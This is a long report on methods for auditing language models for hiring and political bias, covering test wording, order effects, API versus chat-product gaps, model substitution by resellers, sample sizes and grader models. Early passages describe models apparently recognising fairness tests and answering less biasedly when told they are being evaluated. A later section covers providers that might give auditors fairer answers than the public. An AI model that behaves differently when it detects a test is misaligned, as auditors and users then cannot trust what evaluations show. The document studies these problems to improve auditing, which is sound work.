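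In the hobby control, the models called the prompts fairness tests as often as they did the race prompts, so the experiment can't show whether they tied the candidates because the applications were identical or because they recognised a test.

### Does looking like a test change the answers?

The most direct way to find out is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that adding a note to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced bias in almost all the models. This bias was the influence of a model's own values on its answers about a bet involving donations, so demographic bias might respond differently. The note also signals a test far more explicitly than a pair of résumés does. Without the note, most models showed little sign of recognising a test.

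Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested which pronouns six open-weight models use for a person with a trait such as long hair or a moustache. When prompts mentioned gender or gave an explicit instruction, as bias benchmarks often do, the models used "they" more and "he" less. Small changes to prompts from earlier studies often changed the measured gender bias, and sometimes reversed its direction.

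This is good evidence that wording matters, but weaker evidence that the models recognise a test. In one task, the neutral prompt asks for the word that comes to mind, while the test-like prompt asks for the "gendered pronoun". The test-like wording changes the task as well as hinting at its purpose. Gao and Kreiss don't claim that models have a separate internal state for tests.

### Order and forced choices

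A model that compares candidates may favour one because of its place in the list. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, the first-listed candidate gained 0.11 positions. That is about twice the largest demographic difference in the same rankings, but the estimates were too imprecise to show which effect is larger. Their conclusion that verdicts reflect how the audit was constructed "more than demographic bias" is therefore too strong.

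Order matters more when a model has to choose between candidates. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. They chose the woman 56.9% of the time, which order can't explain because Rozado ran each pair again with the names swapped.

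When Rozado asked for a separate rating of each CV instead, women scored only slightly higher, and the difference wasn't significant for any individual model. Both formats favored women, but the gap looked much larger in the forced choice, probably because a forced choice turns even a tiny preference into a decision. An employer who uses a model to pick between finalists should therefore look at the forced-choice result, while one who uses it to score applicants separately should look at the ratings.

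Showing each pair in both orders stops the order from favouring one group, but it can hide a real preference. Suppose a model scores candidate A at 5.1 and candidate B at 5.0, and adds 0.2 to whichever is listed first. At temperature zero, the candidate listed first always wins (5.3 to 5.0 for A, 5.2 to 5.1 for B), so the auditor counts one win each and reports no preference. With a higher temperature and many repetitions, A wins more often overall, because A leads by 0.3 when listed first and B leads by 0.1.

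*Fragile preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2026) used this method to show that order can make a model choose the candidate it prefers less. The résumé tests covered three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. All three tended to favour the first candidate when both were strong and the second when both were weak. In comparisons of a man and a woman at temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time. Yin and colleagues deliberately chose résumés of similar quality, so order probably matters less among ordinary applicants.

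Other audits have found that the format makes little difference. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports similar results whether models compared two applicants or rated each one from 1 to 10. Across the 18 models in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), the average disparity between demographic groups was nearly the same in each hiring format, although other measures of bias varied a good deal.

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a false effect of wording. When they reworded the rating instructions, job applicants with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with White names averaged 3.43. But a scheduling error had paired the Black names with weaker applications, which already scored 0.43 points lower under the original wording. When they used the same applications for both groups, the effect disappeared.

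### Judging models in conversation

*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should stop relying on benchmark answers. The paper tested 13 models on questions from existing fairness benchmarks in 22 layouts, made up of eleven ways of presenting the options, each with the answer either before or after its explanation. On questions about physical appearance, GLM 4.7 Flash had a bias score of +0.122 in one layout and −0.002 in another, on a scale from −1 to +1 where zero is unbiased.

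In the median case, layout accounted for 55% to 90% of the variation in a model's scores, depending on the measure. The calculation compared the effect of layout only with randomness between repeated runs, not with differences between models, so these percentages are less striking than they seem. With 22 layouts and five runs of each, it would attribute about 19% of the variation to layout even if layout had no effect.

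Tang and colleagues propose in-situ evaluation, which measures how a model behaves during an interaction. Two copies of a model discuss a benchmark question, one with an identity, such as a Black physician, and one without. When they disagree, the auditor records how often each copy switches to the other's answer in the next round. An unbiased model should switch to a Black physician's answer as often as to a White physician's. To account for differences in the arguments, the auditor also compares conversations that reveal the identity with ones that hide it.

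In 8 million conversations with eight open-weight models, only GLM 4.7 Flash responded differently to a peer's race or sex on all three benchmarks. It was more easily persuaded by peers described as Black than by those described as White, and by women than by men when the peer was presented as a person.

Some models also changed their answers less often when told that they themselves were Black, older or female. This result shows how a model plays a role, so it is weak evidence of how the model would treat a Black user. Tang and colleagues kept the layout fixed in their main conversation tests. They argue that any effect of layout cancels out when they compare two conditions, but those tests don't show that the method is less sensitive to layout than a benchmark.

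### Why do other hiring audits find gaps?

Vohra and Ravikiran's null result seems to conflict with the small but significant hiring gaps that Gao and colleagues found. Only Qwen3.5-397B was in both audits. In Gao and colleagues' audit, its rate of "yes" answers was 1.04 percentage points higher for Black-named candidates than for White-named ones.

Sample size explains part of the difference. Gao and colleagues tested each model on 24,024 pairs. Vohra and Ravikiran gave each model 120 applications with Black names and 120 with White names for yes-or-no hiring decisions. A gap of 1.04 points would be about one extra "yes" in 120.

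But sample size can't be the whole explanation. Across all five models, Vohra and Ravikiran's plausible range for the gap ran only from 0.5 points in favour of White names to 0.2 points in favour of Black names. It may matter more that they used only twelve applications. If a model clearly accepts or rejects an application, a slight preference for a name won't change its answer, and few of the twelve may have been borderline. Gao and colleagues used thousands of postings and profiles, so they probably had many more borderline cases.

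The audits also signalled race differently. Gao and colleagues used names from earlier field experiments, some of which also suggest social class. Vohra and Ravikiran used names matched on perceived competence and hard work, and this matching may have removed part of the effect.

Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, stated each applicant's race outright and had 18 models rate applications from 0 to 100. Black applicants scored higher than White applicants by 0.94 points for credit, 1.14 for hiring and 1.62 for rental housing, and all three differences were significant. The hiring gap is about 1.1% of the scale's length, and Vohra and Ravikiran's gap of 0.047 points on a scale from 1 to 5 is about 1.2%. The two audits may therefore have found effects of similar size, even though one reports a bias and the other a null result.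 Chupilkin's estimates are more precise partly because all the ratings in a setting used the same basic application, which also makes the estimates harder to generalise.

Random variation between runs can hide a gap too. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni et al., 2026) found no significant demographic differences in the scores or rankings that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol gave to CVs. But over seven runs on the same CVs, any one run left out an average of 30% of the candidates on GPT-6 Luna's usual five-person shortlists and 18% of those on GPT-6.1 Sol's. The study also tested JEV, which returns probabilities for fixed options and barely varies between runs, and found significant gaps of up to 0.37 points out of 100. GPT-6 Luna's estimated gaps were about as large, but its answers varied too much for the gaps to be significant.

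Large audits disagree on the direction of bias, and noise or small samples can't easily explain why. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. The experiment used older models than the five that Vohra and Ravikiran tested, and Lukk classes it as an audit in which models saw several candidates at once. Either difference could explain the disagreement. An auditor could find out by running both formats on the same résumés and models, then repeating the test with newer models.

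## Does a result from the API hold for the product people use?

In most of the audits described so far, auditors sent prompts through an API or ran an open-weight model on their own computers. Most people use these models through a chat product, and ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million users a week. Results from an API audit may not hold for what these users see, because the product adds other software around the model and may run a different version of it.

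### What a chat product adds

The provider's added instructions alone can change the result of a bias audit, as Anthropic's even-handedness test showed. Web search adds text that may have its own slant. Filters can block or replace an answer after the model has written it. Many products also send questions to different models depending on the user's subscription or an experiment the provider is running.

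Memory may matter most for demographic bias, because a product that draws on earlier conversations may have information about a user's religion, age or health that the current question doesn't mention. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent lawsuit which alleges that ChatGPT tailored health answers to a user's religious identity and didn't recommend immediate care for a blood clot in the lung. An audit that sends single questions through the API couldn't detect such a problem.

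Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that researchers still prefer the API because it is cheaper, is easy to automate and lets them control settings such as temperature. When they tested ChatGPT's chat interface, their research assistants had to copy every message by hand. Software can operate the website instead, but a provider's terms of service may restrict this.

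Automated testing of a chat product is also slow. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the providers or triggering their bot detection. At that pace, the 48,048 prompts that Gao and colleagues used to test one model for racial bias in hiring would take 40 days.

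### Comparing the API with the product

Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues put the same questions to seven chat systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and to the closest matching API models. They used nine benchmarks and ran each question five times. They turned off memory and opened a fresh browser profile for each run. They also turned off web search, except in Gemini, where they could only instruct the model not to use it. They sent each question to the chat system and the API within seconds of each other, so that an update between the two tests couldn't explain a difference.

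On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. One of the nine benchmarks, BBQ, tests for bias with questions that describe two people from different social groups and invite a stereotype. For example, a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old apply for a job, and the model is asked which of them is bad with computers. If the text doesn't contain enough information to tell, the right answer is to say so. The table shows each system's accuracy on 200 BBQ questions, with differences calculated before rounding.

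| System | API | Chat product | API minus product (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% | −2.5 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% | +2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 84.0% | +4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.6% | 93.1% | +1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.1% | 93.7% | +3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 94.0% | 91.0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 94.2% | 91.3% | +2.9 |

All seven differences are statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On average, the chat products gave about a third more wrong answers than the API models. GPT 5.3 Instant was the exception, so GPT 5.4 did better than GPT 5.3 through the API but worse in the product.

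Accuracy on BBQ doesn't measure how differently a model treats two groups. A wrong answer may follow a stereotype, go against it, or fail to name a person the text clearly identifies. A product that makes more errors than the API could therefore have the same gap between groups, and the gap could differ even if both make equally many errors.

The study's sycophancy test is closer to a paired-prompt audit. It describes a personal dispute from one side and then from the other, and counts how often the model avoids agreeing with the writer both times. The average score was 79.1% through the API and 67.2% in the products, the largest difference on any of the nine benchmarks. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the score fell from 72.6% to 44.2%. This test doesn't involve demographic groups either, but it shows that using the product instead of the API can strongly affect how consistently a model treats two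 sides.

Wang and colleagues also tried to make the API behave like the products by adding publicly circulated copies of the providers' chat instructions to the API prompts for five systems. The API's answers then varied between runs about as much as the products' did, but the average absolute difference in accuracy between the API and the products fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature and related settings had no significant effect, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in one of eight tests.

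The copied instructions may have been incomplete or out of date. The products may also run different versions of the models than the API does, which outsiders can't check. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) points out that OpenAI's API doesn't offer the responses that ChatGPT gives on the web. An auditor who wants to know how the product behaves therefore has to test it directly.

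### Differences in both directions

In an audit published in April 2026, Kirgis and colleagues had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half through the API and half through the chat interface. Research assistants graded each answer for behaviour such as flattery, reinforcing a delusion or referring the user to help.

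ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface. ChatGPT-5 showed more in the chat interface, by a smaller margin. OpenAI's documentation describes both API models as a way to evaluate the chat product, so results from even a model offered for that purpose may not hold for the product. However, these results come from only 14 conversations per model on each route, and the two human graders agreed only moderately. The same API model also behaved very differently two months later, so the two routes should be tested at the same time.

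In a comparison published in September, Pu and colleagues asked 50 real patients' questions three times through ChatGPT and three times through the API. GPT-5.3 asked for more information in 76% of its answers in ChatGPT and 54% through the API. With GPT-5.4 the difference reversed, to 52% in ChatGPT and 77% through the API. The medical content differed much less. Answers from different routes shared almost as many diagnoses, tests and referrals as repeated answers from the same route. This is mildly reassuring for audits that score decisions instead of style, but the study didn't vary who the patient was.

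Of these three comparisons, only the one by Wang and colleagues included a bias test. The other two show that the routes can differ, as do two further studies:

- *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used BBQ and a safety benchmark to compare what the answers meant. The average similarity between an API answer and a chat answer was 0.63, compared with 0.80 between two API answers and 0.86 between two chat answers.
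- *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave seven models personality questionnaires, and the models scored lower on hostility through the API.

None of the five reports whether a gap between names, such as Gao and colleagues' 3-point gap for Llama-3.1-8B, is the same size in a chat product. An auditor also can't apply a fixed correction to API results, because the differences between the API and the chat product change direction from one model to the next.

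How much the difference between the API and the product matters depends on the claim. Recruiting companies that build software on a model normally use the API, so an API audit is the right starting point for hiring bias, although each company will add its own instructions. Claims about political slant in answers to the public need an audit of the chat product. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) argues that methods for auditing models for dialect bias don't carry over directly to chatbots, and tests Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, as customers use it.

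An auditor who has found a gap through the API could check for it in the product with a smaller test. A test of 1,000 pairs would take about 40 hours at Wang and colleagues' pace. If about 6% of pairs split, as they did for GPT-3.5-turbo in Gao and colleagues' audit, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points, which is small enough to confirm a gap of 3 points but not one of 1 point.

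### Does the API serve the model it names?

An API audit also assumes that the model behind the API is the one the provider advertises. The evidence against this assumption comes mainly from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 services that resell access to well-known proprietary models without documenting where they send customers' requests. It tested 24 of the resellers' endpoints and found that some sold under one model's name gave answers that matched another model's. This doesn't show that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google substitute models on their own APIs.

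A reseller that substitutes another model for the one it advertises could seriously mislead a bias audit. If the substitute answers every request, the audit's result applies to the wrong model. If it answers only some, the result averages the two models' gaps, weighted by how many pairs each answers. For example, if the named model has no gap, the substitute favours Black names by 3 points, and the substitute answers 10% of the pairs, the auditor will measure a gap of about −0.3 points.

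An auditor can run the named model on a trusted computer and compare its answers with the API's, but a mismatch doesn't prove that the API runs a different model, because the same model can give different answers on different hardware and software. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for two open-weight models, always picking the most likely token. The API's text never exactly matched the text they generated themselves.

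A model equality test therefore compares samples of answers statistically. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, propose a version that needs only one API answer per prompt:

1. Send a prompt to the API once, and to a trusted copy of the model many times, such as 100.
2. Score every answer by how predictable its words are according to the trusted copy.
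3. Find where the API's answer ranks among the trusted copy's answers.
4. Repeat this for many prompts and check whether the ranks are spread evenly.

If both samples come from the same model, the API's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If the API's answers repeatedly rank among the least predictable, they probably came from a different model or different settings.

Honest providers also run the same model with different settings, and *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for this. It measures how surprising each API answer is under the named model, compared with what that model would normally write. It then estimates the temperature that best fits the whole batch of answers, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings, and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. The test flags the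 provider if this count is higher than any of a range of legitimate settings would normally produce.

The company tried this on 26 endpoints that it had classed as honest, all serving one of two open-weight models. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each endpoint. The company then simulated providers that used a substitute for 10% of requests. With 200 requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 settings. The test did much worse when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one such setting, it detected nothing even with 400 requests.

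A flag doesn't prove that the provider used a different model. One provider openly adds its own instructions to every request, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Added instructions can change the result of a bias audit, so an auditor would still want to know about them.

All these tests need a trusted copy of the named model, which is why Zhu and colleagues limit theirs to open-weight models. Outsiders have no such copy of GPT or Claude. They could compare two companies' versions of the same proprietary model, but a difference wouldn't show which company, if either, serves the genuine one.

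### When the provider controls what the auditor sees

A provider could also give auditors fairer answers than it gives everyone else. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues consider a regulator who can only question a company's system through an interface the company runs. They prove that if the company adjusts the answers to meet the fairness threshold, the regulator can't detect this from the answers alone.

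Suppose the law requires an impact ratio of at least 0.80 and the regulator measures 0.85 through the API. That result could come from a fair system, or from a company that treats the public differently from the regulator. Sending more questions through the API would make the measurement more precise, but it wouldn't show what the public gets.

This result concerns what could go undetected. The documented cases involve social media data. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite differences between TikTok's official API and its public interface during the 2024 European elections. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) cites inconsistencies in data that Meta gave to researchers, and a dispute over whether Facebook's algorithm behaved differently before and during a study. Such differences can have innocent causes, and none of the cases establishes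 that a company deliberately made itself look fairer. Neither paper gives an example of a language model provider showing auditors fairer answers.

Both papers also assume a worst case, in which the company can tell which questions come from the auditor. An auditor who uses an ordinary customer account and realistic questions is harder to single out. A model may still detect a test on its own, even if the provider is honest.

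### How disagreement between two sources becomes evidence

The first remedy is to compare the official interface with a second source that the company doesn't control, such as answers that ordinary users receive. If the two should match exactly, a single mismatch shows that something is wrong. They usually differ somewhat even when the company is honest, so the auditor has to know how many mismatches to expect.

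A regulator's interface to a hiring tool might have a field for gender, while the public application form has only a name and a résumé. To compare the two, the auditor has to guess each applicant's gender from the first name. If these guesses cause a mismatch in 6% of cases when the company is honest, the auditor would expect about 12 mismatches in 200 cases, and would see more than 18 less than 5% of the time. Thirty mismatches would be strong evidence that the company treats the auditor differently.

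Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method in a simulation, using census data and a simple model that predicts income. The model favoured men so strongly that women's impact ratio was 0.24. The simulated company changed its answers to the auditor just enough to raise the ratio to 0.80. The method had a 70% chance of detecting this when the auditor set aside 127 of its 750 questions for comparing sources, and was nearly certain to detect it with about 340.

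The expected number of mismatches must come from an independent source, such as a census or a survey. If the company supplies the figure, it can overstate how many mismatches are normal, and the test becomes worthless.

This requirement is hard to meet for language models. The natural second source is the chat product, but Wang and colleagues found many differences between products and APIs without any sign of deception. Even repeated runs through the same API disagreed about 3% of the time on whether an answer was correct. Nobody outside the provider knows how much a product should differ from its API when the provider is honest. An auditor could estimate this from questions unrelated to fairness, then check whether the two sources disagree more on fairness questions. But a filter for sensitive topics could cause the same pattern, so greater disagreement would justify asking the provider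 for an explanation but wouldn't prove deception.

### Prior knowledge and cryptographic proofs

An auditor without a second source may still be able to collect cases with known correct answers. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues suggest checking the system's accuracy on these cases as well as its fairness. A company that changes its answers to look fair will usually make some of them less accurate, so an unusually high error rate is a warning sign.

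The auditor must keep these cases secret, because the paper proves that a company which knows exactly what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest. Even with secrecy, companies could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points in simulations with photographs and census data. As the number of test cases grew to 5,000, the gap a company could hide shrank to zero in only one of the four situations shown, where the model had to recognise whether a person was smiling.

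The method worked best on the smiling task because that task is easy, so the auditor can expect high accuracy and treat even a few extra errors as suspicious. Many bias audits have no correct answers to check against. Models from two honest providers may reasonably give different answers about whether to interview a candidate, and there is no single correct speech on immigration. The method is better suited to tests such as Elbouanani and colleagues' labelling task, where each sentence determines the correct label.

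Cryptographic methods could in principle let an auditor verify that the same model answered both the audit and the public. The company would first commit to one model, then use zero-knowledge proofs to show that this model produced the answers in both cases, without revealing its weights. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues mention two such systems for fairness audits, Confidential-PROFITT and FairProof, but note that both systems need the company's cooperation and are technically restrictive.

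Such proofs also require a lot of extra computation for large language models. Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware more practical. The processor runs the model in a protected area and certifies which software and weights it used. In their test with a small model, the protection reduced the number of tokens generated per second by less than 3% when the system was busy and by about 15% when it handled one request at a time. Users must trust the hardware's maker, and the provider still has to agree to use the hardware.

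For a chat product, the certificate would also have to cover the instructions, memory, routing and filters. Otherwise, the auditor and the public could use the same model and still get different answers.

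## How quickly can a new release be audited, and how soon must the audit be repeated?

An auditor who already has a question set can measure a new model's hiring gap on the day of its release, because collecting the answers takes minutes or hours. Preparing the questions, reading a sample of the answers and writing up the result take days. The result may soon be out of date, because providers change and replace their models on their own schedules.

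### From release to publication

Most of the work comes before the release. The auditor writes the prompts, a rule for reading the answers, and an analysis plan that includes the main comparison and how to handle refusals. Fixing the plan before seeing any answers stops the auditor from choosing whichever measure shows the largest gap.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how models treat startup founders and froze the plan for the last part of the study on October 18, 2026, before sending the first request. Facchini later changed the main measure but reported the results under both plans, so readers can see that the change made little difference. The preference in question appeared in 34 of 36 tests under the original plan and 33 under the revised one.

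Once the model is available, the auditor should request a fixed version, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, because a general name such as "gpt-4.1" may point to a newer version next month. The auditor should then run a pilot of perhaps 200 pairs to look for refusals, unreadable answers and design faults like the copied pain ratings that Young and Matthews found.

Unreadable answers can distort the measured gap between groups if they are more common for one group. In Facchini's study, only 251 of 248,400 answers broke the required one-line format. But in one model's run, they were concentrated among founders with minority names and less prestigious universities, so discarding them would have slightly exaggerated the model's preference for elite universities. Facchini recovered all of them with a fixed rule that reads the last valid line.

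In the main run, the auditor should send the pairs in random order, with the two prompts in each pair close together. A model's behaviour may drift during the run, and if all the prompts about one group go first, the drift will look like bias. Facchini sent prompts in blocks, and in one run GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for elite universities was about 50% larger in the second half than in the first. That difference could be chance, but random order would have kept any drift from looking like bias.

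The auditor should also save every prompt and answer, along with the model name that the API returns. Facchini didn't record that name in September 2025. A year later, OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough to confirm which model had answered, and the only remaining evidence was the code that sent the requests.

The table gives rough times for an audit through an API. The times for human work are estimates.

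| Step | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Write the questions, scoring rule and analysis plan | Days or weeks, before the release |
| Run a pilot and read the answers | A few hours |
| Run the full test | Half an hour to a day |
| Grade the answers with software or a grader model | Minutes to a few hours |
| Check a sample by hand | Half a day to two days |
| Analyse and publish, with the model's identifier, the settings and the date | A day to several weeks |

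### Audits published soon after a release

Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing language models, used its own product to audit Grok 4 in July 2025, the month xAI released the model. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* therefore also advertises the product. The audit instructed Grok 4 and three other models to agree or disagree with each of 2,500 political statements in one sentence, without hedging. A grader model then scored each answer from 0 (strongly right-wing) to 1 (strongly left-wing). Collecting the 10,000 answers took 20 minutes and cost about $280.

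Grok 4 averaged 0.655, which is left of centre, although critics had expected a right-wing model. Promptfoo repeated the grading with four different models, and Grok's average stayed between 0.63 and 0.69, so the result is a fairly reliable description of its answers to those statements.

Other parts of the audit are less reliable. Promptfoo calls Claude Opus 4 the most centrist of the four models, but Claude's average was 0.646, only 0.009 below Grok's. Given the variation Promptfoo reports, the standard error of that difference is about 0.01, so the two models may be equally close to the centre. The shares of GPT-4.1's answers that Promptfoo classes as left, centre and right add up to 104.8%. Promptfoo also names three different models as its main grader in different places, including GPT-5, which came out only in August. A few more days of checking could have caught these problems.

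Even when researchers collect answers quickly, they generally publish weeks or months later. Facchini tested Claude Fable 5.1 on September 14, 2026, thirteen days after its release, and published the results in November. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a political test of several leading chatbots, conducted in February and March and published in April. Developers can also be slow to publish. OpenAI published its political bias results for GPT-5 in October 2025, as Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported, about two months after the model's release.

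The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models for national slant. An early evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. The test measures how often a model's answers match party talking points. In December, NIST (2025) published results from a version with more questions, so the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. CAISI has kept evaluating new models in 2026, but the main finding in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from April, was about capabilities.

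### How many pairs are enough?

The number of pairs an auditor needs depends on the smallest gap worth finding. In a paired test with yes-or-no answers, score each pair +1 if only the first candidate gets a "yes", −1 if only the second does, and 0 if they get the same answer. The gap, g, is the average of these scores. If d is the share of pairs that split, the scores have a variance of d − g², so with n independent pairs

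standard error of the gap = √((d − g²) / n).

A gap is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The measured gap will vary around the true one, so to have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total. Setting g equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 7.84 × (d − g²) / g².

In Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, d was 0.058 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The table shows what a test of a similar model would need. The costs are based on 2.8 cents per prompt, Promptfoo's average in 2025. The times are based on 82 prompts a minute, the average speed of one of Facchini's runs with Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026.

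| Smallest gap to find | Pairs | Prompts | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 500 | 1,000 | $28 | 12 minutes |
| 2 points | 1,130 | 2,260 | $63 | 28 minutes |
| 1 point | 4,540 | 9,080 | $254 | 1.9 hours |
| 0.5 points | 18,200 | 36,400 | $1,019 | 7.4 hours |

Finding a gap half as large takes about four times as many pairs. A model that splits more pairs also needs a larger test. Llama-3.1-8B split 15% of its pairs in the same hiring audit, so finding a 2-point gap would take about 2,960 pairs instead of 1,130. The pilot gives only a rough first estimate of d, since 200 pairs would include about 12 split pairs at GPT-3.5-turbo's rate.

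The formula covers one comparison in one model. An auditor who tests fourteen models and applies the Bonferroni correction needs about 1.8 times as many pairs for each model. Clustering, as when several pairs share one job posting, can raise the number further.

The cost depends mostly on how much the model writes. Suppose a provider charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A 300-token prompt with a one-word answer then costs about 0.16 cents, and the test for a 2-point gap costs less than $4. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the same test costs about $60.

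Speed varies even more. In Facchini's run with Claude Fable 5.1, the first 1,080 answers took 48 minutes and the other 4,320 took 18 minutes. The test for a half-point gap would take 27 hours at the slower pace and two and a half hours at the faster one. Providers also limit how many requests an account can send per minute, so an auditor should check the limit before release day.

Auditing through a chat product is far slower than either. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours. At that rate, the 2-point test would take 45 hours and the half-point test 30 days.

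### Choosing the next question as the audit runs

An auditor can sometimes use fewer queries by choosing the next questions based on the answers so far. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor).

BAFA measures the gap between groups in how accurately a model ranks text. For a model that scores online comments for toxicity, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If the AUC is 0.90 for comments about White people and 0.76 for comments about Black people, the gap is 0.14.

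The auditor starts with a large collection of comments, each labelled as toxic or harmless and by the group it concerns. The method then works as follows:

1. Query the audited model on a few comments from each combination of group and label.
2. Train two small language models, called surrogates, on the auditor's own computer. Both have to reproduce the audited model's scores on the comments queried so far, to within about 0.01. One surrogate is trained to make the gap across the whole collection as large as possible, and the other to make it as small as possible.
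3. Treat the two surrogates' gaps as upper and lower bounds, and the midpoint as the estimate.
4. Find the comments on which the surrogates disagree most, and query the audited model on the top 16.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the bounds are close enough together or the budget runs out.

If the surrogates score an unqueried comment at 0.9 and 0.2, querying the audited model will show that at least one of them is wrong. Correcting that surrogate usually brings the bounds closer together. The auditor would probably learn much less from querying a comment that both surrogates score at 0.6.

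Hartmann and colleagues compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which picks examples at random while keeping each group's share fixed. The table shows how many queries each method needed to bring its average error below a target.

| Audited model | Target error | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity model with planted bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Toxicity model with planted bias | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
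| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The toxicity model was easy to audit. Hartmann and colleagues had deliberately trained it on wrong labels, mostly for comments about Black people, to create a gap of about 0.14. It was also related to BERT, the small model they used for the surrogates. Even for this model, the reduction in queries is uncertain. The plausible range for stratified sampling ran from 1,268 to 7,652 queries, so BAFA may have needed about a ninth as many rather than a forty-first.

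The test on GPT-4.1-mini is closer to a real audit. The model scored how likely the person in each short biography was to be a professor, and the auditors compared its accuracy for men and women. The true gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap. BAFA's bounds contained the true gap only 33% to 37% of the time, depending on the version, compared with at least 95% for the toxicity model. The misses were usually small, about 0.01 on average, but an auditor shouldn't present the bounds as a 95% confidence interval.

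BAFA also needs correct labels and numerical scores. A name-swapping test of hiring has no correct answer for each candidate, so this version of BAFA can't measure its gap. A full run of 75 rounds takes about four to six hours on one graphics processor. With GPT-4.1-mini, BAFA saved about 1,400 queries, which an ordinary API could answer in under 20 minutes. BAFA makes more sense for a chat product, where reducing the number of questions from 1,748 to 340 would cut the time needed to ask them from about 35 hours to about 7, provided that the product will give a numerical score.

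### Can another model grade the answers?

Grader models save a lot of reading. Promptfoo had four models grade all 10,000 political answers, which produced 40,000 judgements. A person who spent a minute on each judgement would need about 17 working weeks.

Grading errors can hide a gap or create one. Suppose a grader decides whether each answer is a refusal and gets a fraction e of them wrong, whichever group they concern. Then

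measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap.

If the grader mislabels 5% of refusals and 5% of other answers for both groups, a 10-point gap in refusal rates shrinks to 9 points. Errors that differ by group are worse. If a model never refuses, but the grader wrongly marks 4% of the answers about one group as refusals and 1% of those about another, the audit will show a 3-point gap that doesn't exist.

Graders can also be biased. In Promptfoo's test, GPT-4.1 gave the answers an average score of 0.718, while Claude Opus 4 gave the same answers 0.658. That gap is two-thirds the size of the gap between GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 in the main results. Comparing scores from audits that used different graders is therefore risky, though the graders largely agreed on which answers were further left.

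Promptfoo's data give no good evidence for its additional claim that GPT-4.1 favours itself. The claim is based on GPT-4.1 scoring its own answers 0.031 higher than the other graders did, but a higher score on this scale means further left, not better. GPT-4.1 rated most answers as more left-wing than the other graders did. Its scores for all the answers together were about 0.037 higher than the other three graders' average, which is close to the gap for its own answers.

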